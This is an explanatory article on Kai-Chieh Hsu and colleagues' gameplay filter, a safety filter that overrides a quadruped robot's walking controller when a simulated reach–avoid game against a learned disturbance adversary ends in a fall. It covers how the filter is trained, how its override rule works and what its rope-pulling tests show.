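# Kai-Chieh Hsu's work on gameplay filters for robot safety

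## What problem does the gameplay filter address, and what was Hsu's part in it?

A gameplay filter is a program that monitors a robot's ordinary controller and overrides it when a simulated contest against a learned adversary ends in failure. Duy P. Nguyen and Kai-Chieh Hsu developed it as doctoral students at Princeton University with their adviser, Jaime Fernández Fisac, and Wenhao Yu and Jie Tan of Google DeepMind. They tested it on two four-legged robots and presented it at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2024.

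In one test in *Gameplay Filters* (2024), a robot walks towards a goal while a person pulls on a rope attached to its torso. The robot's legs are controlled by a task policy, which does the robot's job without regard to safety. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues wrote this policy by hand as a gait planner for walking forwards and sideways. It doesn't account for the rope, so a hard enough pull makes the robot fall.

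A safety filter checks the actions that the task policy proposes before they reach the motors, and replaces those that would endanger the robot. The replacements come from a fallback policy, which here is a learned safety policy until the robot reaches a stable stance and a simple stance controller after that. The alternative, a single controller trained both to walk and to stay upright, often needs retraining for every new task and may unexpectedly put the task ahead of safety. A filter that doesn't depend on the task can work with any walking controller.

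The designer still has to define what counts as danger. The failure set contains all states the robot must never enter, which for these robots means any state in which a part other than a foot touches the ground. Nguyen and colleagues track the four knees and the eight corners of a tight box around the torso. Their margin function *g* is the smaller of two values, the height of the lowest corner minus 10 centimetres and the height of the lowest knee minus 5 centimetres. A negative margin means failure. This rule is slightly stricter than contact, since a torso corner 9 centimetres off the floor already counts as a failure.

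The designer must also specify the conditions under which the robot has to avoid failure, called the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers of self-driving cars did much to formalise this idea, and their ODDs may restrict the weather, the roads or the time of day. The ODD for the quadrupeds is flat ground and a force of up to 50 newtons on the torso, about the weight of a 5-kilogram load. Six numbers describe the force, three for its direction and strength and three for the point where it acts. The same force also stands in for errors in the simulator. If a real leg moves a little differently from the simulated one, the model represents the difference as the effect of a push on the robot. It is an assumption that 50 newtons is enough to cover such errors.

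### The perfect filter

A robot can be outside the failure set at this instant and still be unsafe. Halfway through a fall, it may have only its feet on the ground but no way left to recover. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), gives the example of a drone that has not crashed yet but is already unsafe because it is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

They therefore define a safe set as a region outside the failure set where some control policy can keep the robot forever. In the worst-case version, the policy must do this against every disturbance in the ODD. Safe sets are often easy to find but of little use. For example, a robot that never moves will never collide with a wall. Prototype self-driving cars had a milder version of this problem when they failed to find a safe merge onto a busy highway and took the exit ramp instead. A designer wants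 the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever.

With the maximal safe set, one could build a "perfect" filter. At each state, the filter would find the actions that keep the next state inside the set under every allowed disturbance. If the task policy proposed one of these actions, the filter would let it through unchanged. Otherwise, it would substitute one of them. A robot that started inside the set would never fail. The filter would also sacrifice no performance that could be achieved safely, because the best task policy used with it would do as well as the best controller that meets the safety requirement directly. The robot on the end of the rope could lean and stagger as its gait planner directed, and the filter would step in only when the next action could leave the robot unable to recover.

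### Why exact methods fail on a legged robot

There is a general method for computing the maximal safe set, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It treats safety as a game between a controller that tries to stay out of the failure set and a disturbance that tries to force the robot into it. Each state *x* gets a value *V*(*x*), the smallest margin the robot will ever have from there on if both sides play as well as possible. The value obeys an equation that goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who pioneered the study of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s:

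V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

Here *u* is the robot's action, *d* is the disturbance, and *f* gives the next state. The value of a state is the smaller of its current margin and the value of the next state after the robot's best action and the most damaging disturbance. The states with a value of zero or more make up the maximal safe set.

Solving the equation takes too much computation when the system has many variables. The standard solver lays a grid over all possible states and works backwards in time until the values settle, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten grid points per variable, six variables need a million points and 36 variables need 10^36. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous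 variables, and the 2023 review puts it at six. An accurate model of a drone in free flight needs 12 variables.

The quadruped model has 36 state variables. Six describe the position and orientation of the torso, and twelve describe the joints, since each of the four legs has two at the hip and one at the knee. The other 18 are the rates of change of these quantities.

Many earlier safety filters for legged robots rely on a control barrier function, which is positive inside some safe region and whose rate of decrease the filter limits at every step. Finding a valid one for a complicated machine is hard, so designers used reduced-order models, which keep only a few of the variables, and built the function around a particular stable gait. The resulting assurance holds near that gait. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) object in the proceedings version of *Gameplay Filters* that such filters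 tend to restrict agility too much and can still fail once something knocks the robot away from nominal conditions. The risk of failure is serious because a robot stumbling at the end of a rope has already left its nominal gait.

Earlier filters based on machine learning also involved compromises. Tan and Yu had worked with Yang and colleagues on a 2022 method that simulates the robot's future motion and checks whether the robot enters any of a set of trigger states, which the designers chose by rule of thumb. Hsu had led another project, Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, in which a learned value function triggers the filter. Both methods used simplified dynamics and controlled the robot through velocity commands. Such a filter can slow or turn the robot, but it cannot itself place a leg to brace against a pull. The gameplay filter works with all 36 variables and commands the twelve joints individually.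 In exchange, it gives up the exact maximal safe set and approximates the perfect filter with learned policies.

### Hsu's path to the paper

Hsu earned a degree in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University in 2019 and started a doctorate at Princeton that autumn. According to the team page of Fisac's group, the Safe Robotics Lab, Hsu joined the lab in the autumn of 2020 and Nguyen started a doctorate in the spring of 2021.

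The 2021 paper on reach–avoid reinforcement learning, to which Hsu and Vicenç Rubies-Royo contributed equally, offered a method that did not need a grid. Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise a sum of rewards, which suits safety badly because a long stretch of good behaviour can outweigh a crash. Hsu and colleagues derived a learning rule for reaching a target set without first entering the failure set, and proved that the basic form of the algorithm converges. The proof does not apply to the neural networks used for larger problems, so they treated the learned policy there as an "untrusted oracle" whose output a supervisory program must check against a model before the robot relies on it. The gameplay filter keeps this combination of a learned policy and a supervisory check, although the 2021 formulation had no adversary.

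Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, which the journal *Artificial Intelligence* accepted in November 2022, gives statistical guarantees that hold if the robot's operating environments come from the same distribution as its training environments. Instead of relying on that distribution, ISAACS, which Hsu wrote with Nguyen and Fisac in 2023, trained the safety policy jointly with a disturbance policy that tries to defeat it. At runtime, ISAACS checked all the states the robot might reach under any allowed disturbance. That check is slow to compute in high dimensions, and if the estimate of the reachable states is loose, the filter intervenes too often. The gameplay filter keeps the two jointly trained policies but replaces the check with a single simulated game between them.

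Hsu, Haimin Hu and Fisac set out the general theory in a review the same year. They showed that filters from separate literatures have the same parts: a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. Suppose the monitor passes an action only if the fallback could keep the robot safe afterwards, and the filter blocks whatever the monitor rejects. Then if the fallback can keep the robot safe at the start, it will always be able to, even if it never takes over.

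Hsu's thesis, *Scaling Full-Stack Safety for Learning-Enabled Robot Autonomy*, dates from May 2024. The Safe Robotics Lab announced the defence that month, and the first public version of the gameplay paper appeared the same month. Hsu's personal website describes the thesis as a set of safety algorithms that scale to high-order systems and handle complex deployment conditions without being needlessly conservative. Hsu interned on self-driving software at NVIDIA in 2022 and at Qualcomm in 2023. NVIDIA's profile page, *Kai-Chieh Hsu*, lists safe reinforcement learning and reachability analysis among Hsu's interests. In July 2024, four months before the conference, Hsu joined the self-driving company Nuro as a machine learning research scientist, a job the website still listed in October 2025.

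Nguyen is listed first on the gameplay paper and Hsu second, with a note marking them as equal contributors. Nguyen and colleagues do not divide the credit further, so there is no basis for assigning the training method, the runtime filter or the robot experiments to Hsu alone. Hsu was, however, first or joint first author of the earlier publications on the filter's main components, and Nguyen co-authored both Sim-to-Lab-to-Real and ISAACS.

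### The case for worst-case safety

The change from Sim-to-Lab-to-Real to ISAACS was also a change in the kind of promise a filter makes. A probabilistic guarantee has the form

P(the robot never enters the failure set) ≥ 1 − δ

for some stated distribution of disturbances and some small δ. A worst-case guarantee, which control theorists call robust, requires that the robot never enter the failure set under any sequence of disturbances from a stated range. The two amount to the same thing if δ is zero and the distribution covers the whole range. With any larger δ, a catastrophe can happen even though every modelling assumption was correct.

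In an appendix to the gameplay paper, the five authors defend the worst-case version. A robot with a 50-newton ODD must withstand every push up to 50 newtons, including one that catches its stance at the weakest point. They argue that nobody certifies an elevator for 95% of loads up to 300 kilograms, or a bridge for 99% of earthquakes up to magnitude 8, and that if either fails within its limits, the public rightly sees it as a broken promise. They want the same standard for robots wherever people could get hurt. The Safe Robotics Lab likewise writes on its home page that safety means "more than a low probability of failure".

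In their 2023 review, Hsu and colleagues are more open to probabilistic guarantees. They accept such guarantees for low-stakes uses such as robot vacuum cleaning, where a rare bump is tolerable. But they worry about high-stakes settings such as driving, where the most dangerous events are often so improbable that they barely affect a statistical assessment.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the designer controls how cautious the robot is, because the filter prepares only for the worst case within the ODD, and the designer chooses the ODD. This is their reply to the common objection that a robot which prepares for the worst will be too timid to be useful. The designer should remove any events they don't care about from the ODD, and the robot is right to guard against the rest. To help with this choice, the filter logs the simulated failure that prompted each override of the task policy, so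 the designer can judge whether the robot ought to have avoided it.

This seems logically right, but it moves the difficulty into the choice of the ODD. Someone has to choose a limit of 50 newtons rather than 80, and the obvious way is to ask how often harder pulls are likely to occur, which brings back the question of probability. Limits on other people's behaviour are much harder to specify than limits on force. Hsu, Hu and Fisac concede in their review that worst-case assumptions lead to the "freezing robot" problem, in which the robot becomes so cautious that it can hardly do its job. They list less conservative assurances for driving and robotic caregiving among the field's open problems. A designer could make a delivery robot less cautious by excluding a pedestrian's sudden step sideways from the ODD, but then the guarantee would no longer cover a pedestrian who did that.

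## How are the safety policy and its adversary trained?

Nguyen and colleagues train two neural networks by having them play a game against each other repeatedly in simulation. The safety policy moves the robot's twelve joints, and the adversary pushes and pulls on the torso with up to 50 newtons of force, a limit set by the designer. They are looking for the most harmful push within that limit and how the legs should respond to it.

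### The reach–avoid game

The equation for the maximal safe set requires the robot to stay out of the failure set forever, but a simulation has to stop, and a robot that is still upright when it does may already be toppling. The reach–avoid game therefore adds a target set, and the robot wins if it reaches this set without first entering the failure set. The target set consists of low stances with all four feet on the ground. A simple stance controller can hold these stances indefinitely, so a robot that reaches one can stay safe from then on. Nguyen and colleagues chose the stances empirically and have no proof that the controller can always hold them.

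The target margin *ℓ* is the smallest of eight numbers, and it is zero or more inside the target set and negative outside it. Six of the numbers measure how far the torso's three rotation rates are below 10 degrees per second and its three velocities are below 0.2 metres per second. The other two measure how far the highest torso corner is below 40 centimetres and the highest foot is below 5 centimetres. Because these quantities have different units, the sign of *ℓ* is more informative than its size.

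The outcome of a game combines *ℓ* with the failure margin *g*:

J = max over τ of [ min { ℓ(x_τ), min over s ≤ τ of g(x_s) } ]

The score at each moment τ is the smaller of the target margin at that moment and the lowest failure margin so far. The outcome is the highest score at any moment in the game. It is zero or more only if the robot was in the target set at some moment and had not failed before then.

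Here is a game of four steps, with invented numbers:

| Step | g | Lowest g so far | ℓ | Smaller of ℓ and lowest g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.02, so the robot wins. If a knee dipped a centimetre below its allowed height at step 3, *g* there would be −0.01. The lowest *g* so far at step 4 would also be −0.01, and so would the outcome. The robot would lose, even though it would finish in the same stable stance.

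If both sides play as well as possible, the value of a state obeys a version of the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min { g(x), max { ℓ(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] } }

This equation adds only the target margin to the one for pure avoidance. The robot gets the larger of its current target margin and the value of the next state, since it can either count itself as having reached the target or keep playing. The current failure margin still caps the result. In the four-step game, the last state is worth 0.02, and so is each earlier state. If the knee dips at step 3, that state is worth −0.01 and the earlier states are worth at most that, because reaching the target later doesn't undo a failure.

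### The training loop

Solving this equation exactly is infeasible with 36 variables, so the training approximates the solution. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) describes the training loop for a game of pure avoidance, and the gameplay filter adds the target set to this game. The loop trains the safety policy, the adversary and a critic, a neural network that predicts the game's outcome from a state and both players' actions.

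The loop begins with simulated games. At each step, the safety policy picks a change in the twelve joint angles, the adversary picks a force, and the PyBullet physics simulator computes the next state. The adversary's choice consists of six numbers, three of which set the point where the force acts. This point can be up to 10 centimetres forwards, backwards or sideways from the body's origin, and up to 5 centimetres above it. The first version of *Gameplay Filters* also assumes that the worst force always has the full strength of 50 newtons, so the adversary chooses only its direction and location.

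The program saves each step in a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the training draws random samples. A sample contains the state, both actions, the next state and the two margins there. For each sample, the program computes a target for the critic:

y = γ · min { g′, max { ℓ′, Q′ } } + (1 − γ) · min { ℓ′, g′ }

Here *g′* and *ℓ′* are the margins at the next state, and *Q′* is the critic's prediction from there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the formula treats the game as having a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next state. Suppose the next state is step 3 of the winning game, the critic predicts 0.02 from there, and γ is 0.9. The target is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.05), or 0.013. As γ approaches 1, the target approaches the value given by the Isaacs equation. Training adjusts the critic's weights to bring its prediction closer to the target. *Q′* comes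 from a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target from changing abruptly.

Training then adjusts the safety policy's weights to raise the outcome this shared critic predicts, and the adversary's weights to lower it. The updates follow Soft Actor–Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018 that also rewards each policy for randomness in its actions. This reward keeps both policies trying new actions early on, and it shrinks as training proceeds.

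Hsu and colleagues update the safety policy less often than the adversary. They do this because the minimum over *d* sits inside the maximum over *u* in the Isaacs equation, so the adversary may respond to whatever the robot does. Several updates against an unchanged safety policy give the adversary time to find that response. If both were updated at the same rate, the safety policy could look strong only because the adversary had not caught up.

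The program keeps a leaderboard of safety policies and adversaries from earlier in training, because a safety policy trained only against the latest adversary might learn to beat only that one. From time to time, the program adds the current pair to the leaderboard and plays them against the policies already on it. When the leaderboard is full, the program drops the worst performer on each side. ISAACS draws the adversary for each new game from the leaderboard, favouring those with the best records. The quadruped version draws both players from the leaderboard at random.

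Hsu and colleagues tested the loop on a simulated race car with five variables, few enough to compute the exact solution on a grid of 91 million points. Against the true worst-case disturbance, the learned safety policy failed from 10.4% of the states that the exact controller could keep safe. The critic misclassified unsafe states as safe at a rate of 1.4%, and safe states as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. The learned adversary also missed some attacks, so the safety policy survived a simulated game from 12% of the states in which it loses to the true worst case. This is the most dangerous kind of error for a filter that relies on such games, because the filter would not intervene. Nobody can measure this error on the quadruped, since there is no exact solution to compare with.

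### Changes for the quadruped

In some training runs on the quadruped, the adversary always attacked from the same side. The safety policy learned to brace against those pushes but remained vulnerable to pushes from the other side. Nguyen and colleagues fixed this by simulating recorded games again with the sideways component of the adversary's force reversed. The critic's predictions for leaning left and leaning right then became more alike, as did the adversary's attacks in those two cases.

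The researchers had also expected it to help if the two players first trained separately. In this scheme, the safety policy trains with no disturbance, then the adversary trains against that fixed policy, and then the two train together. The first version of the paper reports no noticeable advantage. When the researchers tested saved copies of the safety policy against a strong adversary, the policies that had started joint training from scratch reached a decent level of safety after a similar number of joint training steps. At the end of training, the adversary trains further against the finished safety policy, and the filter uses the resulting adversary.

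The networks are small, with three hidden layers of 256 neurons in each policy and three of 128 in the critic. Nguyen and colleagues used the same training settings for two commercial robots, the Spirit S40 from Ghost Robotics and the Go2 from Unitree. Apart from the robot model in the simulator, they changed only the networks' inputs, adding four signals for the Go2 that indicate which feet are touching the ground.

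A later version of the paper compares its method's speed of learning with that of earlier safety methods, which reward the policy only according to whether the robot has failed. Such a reward is sparse because most steps of a game carry no information about how close the robot came to falling, whereas the margins *g* and *ℓ* change at every step. The methods with sparse rewards consistently needed more games before they began to learn a robust policy. However, each safety policy played against the adversary that had trained alongside it, so one can't tell from the curves alone whether a high score came from a good policy or a poor adversary.

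### Pulling on the robot

Pulling on a real robot avoids this difficulty, because every policy faces the same person with a rope. Nguyen and colleagues pulled the Spirit S40 from the left and the right at low angles (about −6 to 23 degrees) and high ones (about 29 to 57 degrees), with one controller in charge of the legs at a time. They recorded these maximum forces in newtons:

| Controller | Left, low | Left, high | Right, low | Right, high |
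|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety policy | ≥ 100.5 | ≥ 150.3 | ≥ 121.6 | ≥ 121.9 |
| Policy trained with random forces | 46.4 | 43 | 57.2 | ≥ 72.1 |
| Task policy | 83.2 | 96.9 | ≥ 82.8 | 59 |
| Simple stance controller | ≥ 151.9 | ≥ 173.7 | ≥ 140.3 | ≥ 142.6 |
| Safety policy, then stance controller | ≥ 87.1 | ≥ 61.1 | ≥ 99.3 | ≥ 59.1 |

A "≥" marks each figure that has an asterisk in the first version of the paper. In these cases, the robot moved towards the person pulling, who then could not apply more force in ten attempts. These figures are lower bounds, since the robot withstood the force and might have withstood more. The unmarked figures are limits that the testers reached.

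The policy trained with random forces reached its limit at 43 to 57.2 newtons in three of the four directions, and in each of these the learned safety policy withstood more than twice as much force. In the fourth direction both figures are lower bounds, so we can't tell from them which policy is stronger. The last row of the table, which shows the fallback policy that the filter actually uses, is also inconclusive. Its figures are lower than those of the safety policy alone, but this may only be because the robot stepped towards the pull sooner.

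The paper states that the safety policy can withstand "more than about 150 N from all directions", but only one of the four figures in its table reaches 150 newtons. The lowest is 100.5 newtons, which is still twice the 50-newton limit used in training.

The policy trained with random forces came from the 2021 reach–avoid method. In three directions, its figures were even lower than those of the task policy, which ignores safety. Nguyen and colleagues explain that random training prepares a policy for the average push, and that the chance of drawing the worst push shrinks exponentially as the number of disturbance variables grows. With six variables, a learned adversary can find pushes that random sampling would almost never produce.

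Policies trained on rewards, and those trained by ISAACS only to avoid failure, did even worse. They overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled on it. This is the paper's best evidence for including a target set in the game. The reach–avoid policy has to bring the robot to a nearly motionless stance, which is not required of a policy that only has to avoid falling.

The simple stance controller only holds a pose that is already stable. The safety policy has to get the robot into that pose from the middle of a stride or a stumble. Maximum pull forces don't measure how well it does that, so the stance controller's figures of at least 140.3 to 173.7 newtons don't show that learning is unnecessary.

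### Does the training converge?

ISAACS doesn't guarantee that training will settle on a good pair of policies, and the convergence proof for the 2021 method doesn't apply to it. Because both players are learning, they could also keep cycling through the same strategies. For example, each time the safety policy learned to resist pushes from one side, the adversary might switch to pushing from the other, while the safety policy forgot what it had learned before. The leaderboard makes such cycles less likely but doesn't rule them out.

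*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by treating training as a three-player game in which the critic moves first, the safety policy second and the adversary last. It changes the training loop by giving the adversary a learning rate higher than the safety policy's by a fixed factor, and by making the critic's weight updates account for how both policies would change in response. ISAACS treats the two policies as fixed during those updates.

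Wang and colleagues prove that the training converges to a local equilibrium with probability one if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and the adversary learns faster than the safety policy by a large enough factor. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the adversary's weights makes its attack more damaging, and no small change to the safety policy's weights helps once the adversary has adapted. The proof also assumes that the learning rates shrink in a suitable way and that the random errors in the updates average out to zero.

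This is a real result, but it guarantees much less than a safe robot. The theorem doesn't give the size of the region from which training converges, and networks normally start from random weights, so an engineer can't tell whether the theorem applies to a given run. A local equilibrium also doesn't necessarily solve the Isaacs equation. The adversary's attack may be better than any similar one, while a very different push would still topple the robot. The implementation also departs from the theorem. The full critic update takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary Soft Actor–Critic update, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation that takes about 1.8 times as much. They don't show that the approximation's errors average out to zero.

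Wang and colleagues' simulations support training the adversary at a higher learning rate than its opponent. In one test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while an adversary applied an opposing torque. With Soft Actor–Critic, three different controllers won between 80.25% and 83% of their games against an adversary that had trained at the same learning rate as its opponent. They won between 51.5% and 66.5% against two adversaries that had trained at a higher rate. Those two adversaries, one trained with the new critic update and one without, did about equally well. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an older learning algorithm, Advantage Actor–Critic, the higher rate gave no clear advantage.

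They also compared MAGICS with ISAACS on the Go2. Both policies trained for 1.5 million steps with forces of up to 50 newtons. Under the MAGICS policy, the robot stayed up for the whole 25-second test while a person pulled on it with a peak force above 120 newtons, but under the ISAACS policy it failed at a peak below 120 newtons. The result is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how much better the MAGICS policy is, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often they repeated the test and a person can't pull the same way twice. Both policies ran inside a filter that relies on the critic's prediction, so the test also doesn't show how much a gameplay filter would gain from MAGICS.

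### Setting the adversary's limits from data

In all of these methods, the designer decides what the adversary may do. If the robot's simulator contains forces, a limit in newtons is easy to state. Setting a limit is harder for a robot that learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from camera images. The model represents the scene as a long list of learned numbers, called a latent state, none of which is a force. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a robot arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Whether the egg lands properly depends partly on the oil on the spatula, which the robot can't observe.

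In the LUCID method, the world model predicts the probabilities of possible next latent states, and the adversary shifts these probabilities towards bad outcomes. To stay realistic, the altered prediction must remain close to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). It must also avoid latent states unlike any in the training data, since a world model can assign high probability to physically impossible states.

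Seo and Bajcsy set both limits by conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes few assumptions about the data. They use recorded runs of the robot that the world model has not trained on. For the first limit, they measure the error in the model's prediction at each step and keep the largest error from each run. They then set the limit so that a chosen share of the runs stay below it. In a test with a simulated car, they used 1,000 runs and a share of 99%, so about ten runs exceeded the limit. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, it has at least a 99% chance of staying within the limit at every step.

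For the simulated car, the accuracy of the learned safe set depended heavily on the adversary's limit. Seo and Bajcsy compared the learned set with the exact one when random shifts in position disturbed the car. With the calibrated limit, the method missed 6.6% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms for 2.3% of the safe ones. Halving the limit increased the missed unsafe states to 27.1%, because the adversary was too weak to cause failures that could really happen. Doubling it increased the false alarms to 73.3% of the safe states. On the real robot arm with the egg, a safety filter trained against the calibrated adversary reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

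Judging by these numbers, a limit of 50 newtons could be far too high or too low without anyone noticing during training. A similar calibration for the quadruped might compare simulated and real movements over many recorded walks, and set the force limit high enough to account for nearly all of the differences. The designer would then choose what percentage of the differences to cover instead of choosing a force. But the guarantee would become partly statistical, which Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it would cover only conditions like those in the recordings. If nobody had pulled on the robot during the recordings, the limit would not account for a person pulling it with a rope.

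## How does the filter decide when to override the walking controller?

After training, the filter runs simulations while the real robot walks. In each simulation, the task policy stays in control a little longer and then the safety policy takes over, with the adversary attacking throughout. The task policy keeps control of the real robot only if the simulated robot reaches the target set without falling.

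### The override rule

In its simplest form, the rule checks one action at a time. The first version of *Gameplay Filters* gives this algorithm:

1. Start the simulator from the robot's current state.
2. Simulate one step with the action that the task policy proposes, while the adversary pushes or pulls on the torso.
3. Simulate further steps with the fallback policy controlling the legs, while the adversary keeps attacking.
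4. If the simulated robot enters the failure set, stop and give control of the real robot to the fallback policy.
5. If it enters the target set, stop and let the task policy carry out its action.
6. If neither has happened within *H* steps, give control to the fallback policy.

A win means the robot could make the proposed movement and still come to a stable stop under attack. The real robot doesn't have to stop. The filter plays a new game at the next step, and the robot can keep walking as long as it keeps winning.

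Suppose the gait planner is about to lift a front foot while a person pulls on the rope. In the simulation, the robot lifts the foot, the adversary pulls on the torso, and the safety policy can't get the foot down in time. The filter then blocks the step, and the safety policy takes over while the real foot is still on the ground. On the physical robot, Nguyen and colleagues saw overrides make it lean against a steady pull or spring into a wide stance to stop a fall. The Spirit S40 used no force sensor, so the filter could detect a pull only through its effect on the robot's posture and motion. The simulated game always uses the adversary's force, regardless of what the person is doing.

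### Allowing for delay

A simulated game takes time, and the robot keeps moving while the computer works. Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by making decisions for blocks of *L* steps. Each game begins with a block under whichever policy the filter has already chosen, because it is too late to change that. The task policy controls the next block, and the fallback policy controls the rest of the game. Here is a win followed by a loss, with *L* = 10:

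| Game starts at | Already decided | Task policy tested on | Fallback policy from | Result | Decision for the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Steps 0–9 | Steps 10–19 | Step 20 | Win | Task policy controls steps 10–19 |
| Step 10 | Steps 10–19 | Steps 20–29 | Step 30 | Loss | Fallback policy controls steps 20–29 |

At step 20, the filter starts another game to find out whether the task policy can have control back from step 30.

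The robot should be able to recover after the loss because the fallback policy won the earlier game. In that game, which started at step 0, the fallback policy took over at step 20 and reached the target set. It now takes over the real robot at the same point. If the adversary's attack in that game was the worst possible, no disturbance within the ODD can stop the robot from reaching the target set. The same reasoning applies to every later loss, as long as the robot starts somewhere the fallback policy can keep it safe. Nguyen and colleagues therefore start the robot in the target set.

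A learned adversary may miss an attack in one game and find it in the next, so the simulated robot can fall during the block that the filter has already approved. The algorithm counts this as a loss and switches to the fallback policy at the end of the block. (The formula in the same version of the paper is less strict and ignores falls in that block.)

Testing a whole block also lets the task policy's gait planner adjust its steps to the adversary's pushes during the simulation, whereas a filter that checks a single action evaluates only that action. Nguyen and colleagues add that longer blocks reduce rapid switching when the robot is close to the boundary between winning and losing.

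On the physical robots, the filter ran on a separate computer. About 3.5 times a second, the robot sent its estimated state and the proposed task policy over a wireless link, and the computer replied with a yes or no for the next *L* = 10 steps. Each game could last up to *H* = 300 steps, or 3 seconds according to the paper. The simulator and the filter's logic needed only one core of a laptop processor (an Intel i7-1185G7). The wireless link caused about 70% of the delay. The researchers estimate that the Go2's second onboard computer, which they didn't use, could run the filter with a similar or shorter delay.

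These figures don't fit together. If 300 steps last 3 seconds, ten steps last 0.1 seconds, but the calls to the filter are about 0.29 seconds apart. Ten steps would take that long at 35 steps a second, but 300 steps would then last about 8.6 seconds. The first version of the paper gives *L* = 1 and an average rate of 35 cycles a second, which fits 35 steps a second but not the 3-second horizon. The instructions for Nguyen and colleagues' published code don't give *H*, *L* or the call rate. Perhaps the simulator uses shorter steps than the robot's control loop. If its steps last 0.01 seconds, the game would test the task policy for only 0.1 seconds, while the real robot might follow it for nearly three times as long.

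### What a simulated game proves

The simulation runs the same fallback policy that would control the real robot, and the simulator can compute the motion from both players' actions. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this leaves the adversary as the only uncertain part of the prediction. If the simulated robot falls, the game proves that some disturbance within the ODD would make the robot fail unless the filter intervened. Even a weak adversary can provide this proof, since it needs only one successful attack.

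The argument is correct, but the proof covers only this action followed by this fallback policy. A better fallback policy might have saved the robot after the same action. The proof also depends on the simulator. The 50-newton force is meant to cover errors in the simulated motion, but it doesn't represent errors in the estimated state from which each game starts, such as an error in the tilt of the torso. A simulated fall also doesn't mean that the real robot was about to fall, because the person holding the rope might not have pulled the way the simulated force did.

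The filter also overrides the task policy when the game runs out of time. This is much weaker evidence of danger than a simulated fall, because a robot that is still stumbling after 300 steps might never fall. Nguyen and colleagues write that the filter "isn't falsely crying wolf", which is true only of overrides that follow a simulated fall. They expect few unnecessary overrides with a long horizon, because a robot that can stay safe can usually settle into a stable stance if it has enough time.

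A win in the simulated game shows only that one attack failed. If the adversary is imperfect, a different push might still topple the robot, and the filter would let the task policy continue. In the race car test, games against the learned adversary missed 12% of the safety policy's true failures. The first version of the gameplay paper acknowledges that its neural network may not be the optimal adversary, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against relying on the filter alone in safety-critical systems. Their warning is justified because the adversary's errors can only make the filter too permissive.

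### Why the robot has to reach the target set

A simpler filter could approve the task policy whenever the simulated robot gets through *H* steps without falling. The first version of the paper compares this avoid-only test with the reach–avoid test in simulation, over a range of horizons. With the reach–avoid test, the robot stayed safe in 100% of runs at every horizon, down to *H* = 10. With the avoid-only test and *H* = 10, it fell more often than with no filter.

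A short horizon makes the avoid-only test too permissive and the reach–avoid test too cautious. If the robot is toppling but hasn't hit the ground after ten steps, the avoid-only test approves the action and the reach–avoid test rejects it. If the robot can't win a game in 300 steps, it can't win it in ten, so shortening the horizon can only add overrides to the reach–avoid filter. Designers rarely know in advance how long a horizon a filter needs, and Nguyen and colleagues prefer a filter that is too cautious to one that misses a fall just beyond the horizon.

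The paper attributes the falls under the avoid-only test to excessive optimism. This explains why the filter did little good, but not why the robot fell more often than with no filter. The filter may have switched policies so late that it disrupted a gait that would otherwise have recovered, but the paper doesn't test this.

The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues don't say which disturbances they used in the horizon study. The conditions were presumably easier than in the stress tests in the same version of the paper, where the gameplay filter stayed safe in at most 89% of runs, even against random forces. Frequent overrides also make it easier to stay safe, since a robot that spends most of its time in a low stance has few chances to fall. The result for *H* = 10 also can't apply to the filter with *L* = 10 that ran on the physical robots, because that filter's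 fallback policy takes over only at step 20, and a win before then doesn't count.

The games also end sooner if designers can find a larger target set within which a simple controller can keep the robot, because the robot can reach it in fewer steps. In the extreme case where the target set is the maximal safe set, every safe action would keep the robot inside it, and the filter would hardly need to simulate anything.

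### Other ways to check an action

The critic filter uses the critic's prediction of the game's outcome instead of a simulation. It intervenes if the predicted outcome after the proposed action is below a threshold ε. This takes very little computation, but the designer has to tune ε, which is hard to do before the robot is in use. A low prediction also doesn't give the designer an example of a fall to inspect. Nguyen and colleagues found that the critic was often unreliable, too cautious, or both.

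Another option is to simulate the proposed action and the fallback policy with no disturbance, as Osbert Bastani did in model predictive shielding (2021). A fall here is still a valid warning, because the ODD includes a force of zero. A win is weaker evidence of safety than a win against an adversary, because it shows only that the robot would be safe if nobody pushed it and the simulator were exact.

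ISAACS takes the most cautious approach by accounting for every disturbance in the allowed range. The filter first simulates a path with no disturbance, using the task policy for one step and the learned safety policy after that. It then computes a tracking controller that steers the robot back towards the path, and a region around each point on the path that contains every state the robot could reach under any allowed disturbance. If none of these regions touches the failure set, the filter approves the action. Hsu and colleagues prove that the robot will then stay safe for at least *H* + 1 steps, and indefinitely if the regions also end up inside a target set where a known controller can keep the robot.

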